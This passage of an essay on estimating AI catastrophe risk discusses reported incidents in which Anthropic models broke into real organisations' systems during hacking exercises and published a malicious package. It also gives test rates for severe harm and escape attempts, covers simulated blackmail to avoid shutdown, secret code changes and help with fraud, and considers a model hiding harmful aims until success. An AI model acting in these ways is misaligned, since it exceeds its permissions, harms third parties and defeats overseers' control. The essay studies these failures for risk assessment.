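Developers could also try to estimate the risk from what their models have done. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how the company's models broke into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models had to find secret information on a fictional company's network. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

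Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows. Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident from January 2026. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and repeatedly tried to give up, but couldn't because of another configuration mistake. It then broke into a third party's machine.

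It is tempting to divide these incidents by the number of transcripts that Anthropic searched:

| What Anthropic searched | Runs with a break-in | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 hacking exercises with possible internet access | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The two rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, although six of the seven runs are the same. Neither measures how often Claude breaks into computers in ordinary use. The larger collection includes training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. The smaller one contains only exercises in which the model was told to attack something, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models. To calculate a useful rate, we would need to know how often models in ordinary use face a task that gives them a reason to attack a real system and also have the means to do it.

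The number of incidents is also uncertain. Four of the seven runs involved attacks on the same company in the same exercise, so they are hardly independent. The total also leaves out a case from testing by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions.

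People can also disagree about which incidents involve misalignment. In July, Anthropic thought the first three were closer to an operational failure, since the models had been told that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had recklessly carried on after explaining away evidence that the systems were real or failing to check whether they had permission to attack them. Someone estimating the risk could therefore have counted the same three incidents as zero cases of misalignment in July and three in September.

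### Tests of what models tend to do

A developer can create the tempting situation on purpose and count how often the model misbehaves. This gives a known number of trials, but the result is a conditional probability:

rate in use = how often the situation arises × how often the model acts harmfully in it.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise in which the model could succeed only by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. If people gave Mythos 5.1 a billion tasks a year and one in a million created such a situation, the model would take severely harmful actions in about 330 tasks a year. If one in a billion did, it would do so in about one task every three years. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often these conditions arise in use.

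The 33% is also probably too high for an ordinary task of this kind, because another AI system was trying to make the model misbehave. Whenever Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully, it had said it thought, correctly, that the situation was simulated. It might behave better if it thought the situation was real. However, Mythos 5 had also said its targets were simulated when they were real.

The results vary between scenarios as well:

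| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave an isolated test environment | Attacks on a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 did best of these four models in the first test and worst in the second. All four look safe in the third. A regulator who asked for "the probability that the model misbehaves" could get almost any answer, depending on the scenario the developer chose.

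Other tests look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen in real use. In 2025, researchers reported that models from several developers would blackmail a user in a simulation to avoid being shut down. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues have since described four more failures in simulations, including models that secretly changed code and helped users commit fraud. These case studies can help an analyst find steps missing from a scenario. They aren't a random sample of what models do, so an analyst can't use them to estimate frequencies.

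### From small incidents to catastrophe

Rail engineers often use minor incidents to estimate the risk of serious ones, as Short did with trains passing red signals. This makes sense because a train that has passed a red signal is already partway to a collision, and whether it hits another train depends largely on luck.

The AI incidents differed from the catastrophes that people fear most. In each incident, a single model worked on the task it had been given. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals of their own, coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal what they did. A catastrophe might require all three. We wouldn't learn much about how often a model has a long-term harmful aim from a hundred more cases of reckless hacking. A model with such an aim might behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding, in which case there would be no minor incidents to count.

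However, Mowshowitz's point about incidental harm is a reason not to dismiss the incidents. If recklessness alone can cause a catastrophe once models have enough power and access, the cases from 2026 are early examples of the kind of failure that could lead to one. We don't know which route to catastrophe is more likely, so we don't know how much weight to give the incidents.

The break-ins are better evidence about oversight. The January break-in went unnoticed until August, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed that a model had broken into their systems. An analyst who had assumed that a developer would quickly spot such behaviour in its own tests should now raise the estimated probability that oversight fails. The increase should be smaller for public models, because the models in these tests were running without their usual safeguards.

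### A limit on the speed of progress

Because of these difficulties, some people have looked for something easier to measure than the probability of catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues chose the speed of AI progress. They worry that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress so much that defences against misuse fall behind and people have less time to understand each new model. They don't try to model the harm, because nothing like this has happened before.

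They start from the thresholds of three developers. Anthropic's refers to AI progress at double the normal rate, which they take to mean double for a year. OpenAI's refers to five times the 2024 rate for "several months", and Google DeepMind's to progress "substantially accelerating". If "several months" means three, the first two produce the same amount of extra progress:

(2 − 1) × 1 year = 1 year

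(5 − 1) × ¼ year = 1 year.

Anterola and colleagues propose that all developers adopt the same threshold: AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Checking whether progress has met this threshold takes three steps.

The first step in checking whether AI progress is unusually fast is to measure it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score and can include harder tests as models improve. The second is to set a baseline from a fixed period, because a gradual acceleration would raise a moving baseline, and progress might never look unusually fast. The third is to compare a developer's new model with its best model from at least three months earlier.

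For Mythos Preview, they used scores that Anthropic had calculated with its own selection of tests. The model scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 when it came out 134 days earlier:

(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points per year.

The baseline comes from two older models, which scored 122 and 138 and came out 357 days apart:

(138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points per year.

Progress was about 2.7 times as fast as the baseline, well below the threshold of five times. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach that threshold.

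This result is robust to small errors. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a graph, so each could be slightly wrong, but if we move all four by one point in whichever direction makes progress look faster, the ratio is still only about 3.4. In its robustness to small errors, the threshold is more like a rail calculation than any of the estimates of catastrophe are.

The threshold would also miss a developer whose progress ran at 4.9 times the baseline for two years, a gain of almost eight extra years of progress. Anthropic's own wording would cover this case. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold measures progress made before the new model could help with research. Faster progress might also come from more computing power rather than from AI doing research, although they think it could justify extra precautions whatever the cause.

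The index may also miss skill at AI research, the ability that matters most here. Anthropic's August report describes an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Mowshowitz, it scored only 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's version of the index, about a month of normal progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2, so a check based on public release dates would miss it.

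The threshold is also more like a speed limit than a limit on risk. A speed limit is easy to enforce but doesn't specify the chance of a crash. Likewise, the threshold specifies no probability or severity of harm, and nobody has shown that progress is safe at four times the normal speed but dangerous at five.

### Risk levels in words

Anthropic has also published regular assessments of misalignment risk. Their conclusions are in words:

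| Date | Models | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

None of these conclusions gives a probability. "Very low" could mean one in 1,000 to one reader and one in a million to another. The April wording shows that the risk had gone up, but not whether it had risen by a tenth or become ten times as high.

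For the June entry, the summary of the document that Anthropic published with the two models briefly called the alignment risk "low", before Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the main text. This was probably a drafting error, but unlike Jovicic's guide, the summary contained no arithmetic that a reader could check to find it.

In August the rating rose to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. The change shows that a verbal rating can respond to evidence. But Anthropic hasn't attached numbers to the two levels, so outsiders can't tell whether the incidents justified a bigger or smaller change.

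Reviewers can still challenge the reasoning behind the words. When METR reviewed the case for Opus 4.6 in March, it agreed with the conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence that the model lacked dramatic new abilities, but it is very weak evidence about rare catastrophes, because by the zero-failure bound, six weeks without a catastrophe shows only that the rate is below about 26 a year.

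In May, METR (2026) was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February. Anthropic had argued, partly based on a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone.

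Outside reviewers can find serious faults in an assessment that contains no probability, but they can't tell whether they and the developer mean the same thing by "very low". If Anthropic meant one in a million and METR meant one in 1,000, they would appear to agree even though their estimates differed by a factor of 1,000. Each could avoid this by stating a range, even a very wide one.

Neither METR nor anyone else outside Anthropic reviewed the August report at the request of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to ask for such a review. Mowshowitz thinks the trust should use that power next time, though a review may be harder to do well by then. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic had become less confident in its "low" rating for automated research because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

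### Deciding with a rough estimate

Supporters of rough estimates can accept nearly all of these objections. Their best reply is that developers have to decide how much to spend on safety anyway, and many of those decisions don't require a precise number. Touzet and colleagues argue that uncertainty is a reason to build risk models, because people can use them to organise what they know and to weigh risks against costs and benefits.

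Take the four-step example again, and suppose that a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. A developer could halve the risk with a safeguard that costs $10 million a year. The safeguard is worth its cost if the risk is above

$10 million ÷ (½ × $1 trillion) = 1 in 50,000 per year.

If the errors in the four steps are independent, there is about an 88% chance the risk is above this level. At the average risk of one in 4,300, the safeguard would prevent about $117 million of expected damage a year, nearly 12 times its cost. The developer should buy it, even though the estimate has a 170-fold range.

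A developer can sometimes compare safeguards with even less information. Halving the chance that oversight fails halves the total risk, whatever the total is. If a second safeguard costs the same but reduces the chance of failure by only a tenth, the developer can choose between them without estimating how likely a harmful aim is. This works only if the safeguards don't affect the other steps.

The $1 trillion is as uncertain as the probabilities, and someone who raises it far enough can justify any expense, so the calculation is more convincing for a cheap safeguard than for an expensive one. If the safeguard cost $1 billion a year, it would be worth buying only if the risk were above one in 500, which is higher than nearly all of the plausible values.

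The same estimate doesn't help a regulator who has set a limit of one in 10,000 a year, because the middle value is exactly at the limit and the true risk is as likely to be above it as below.
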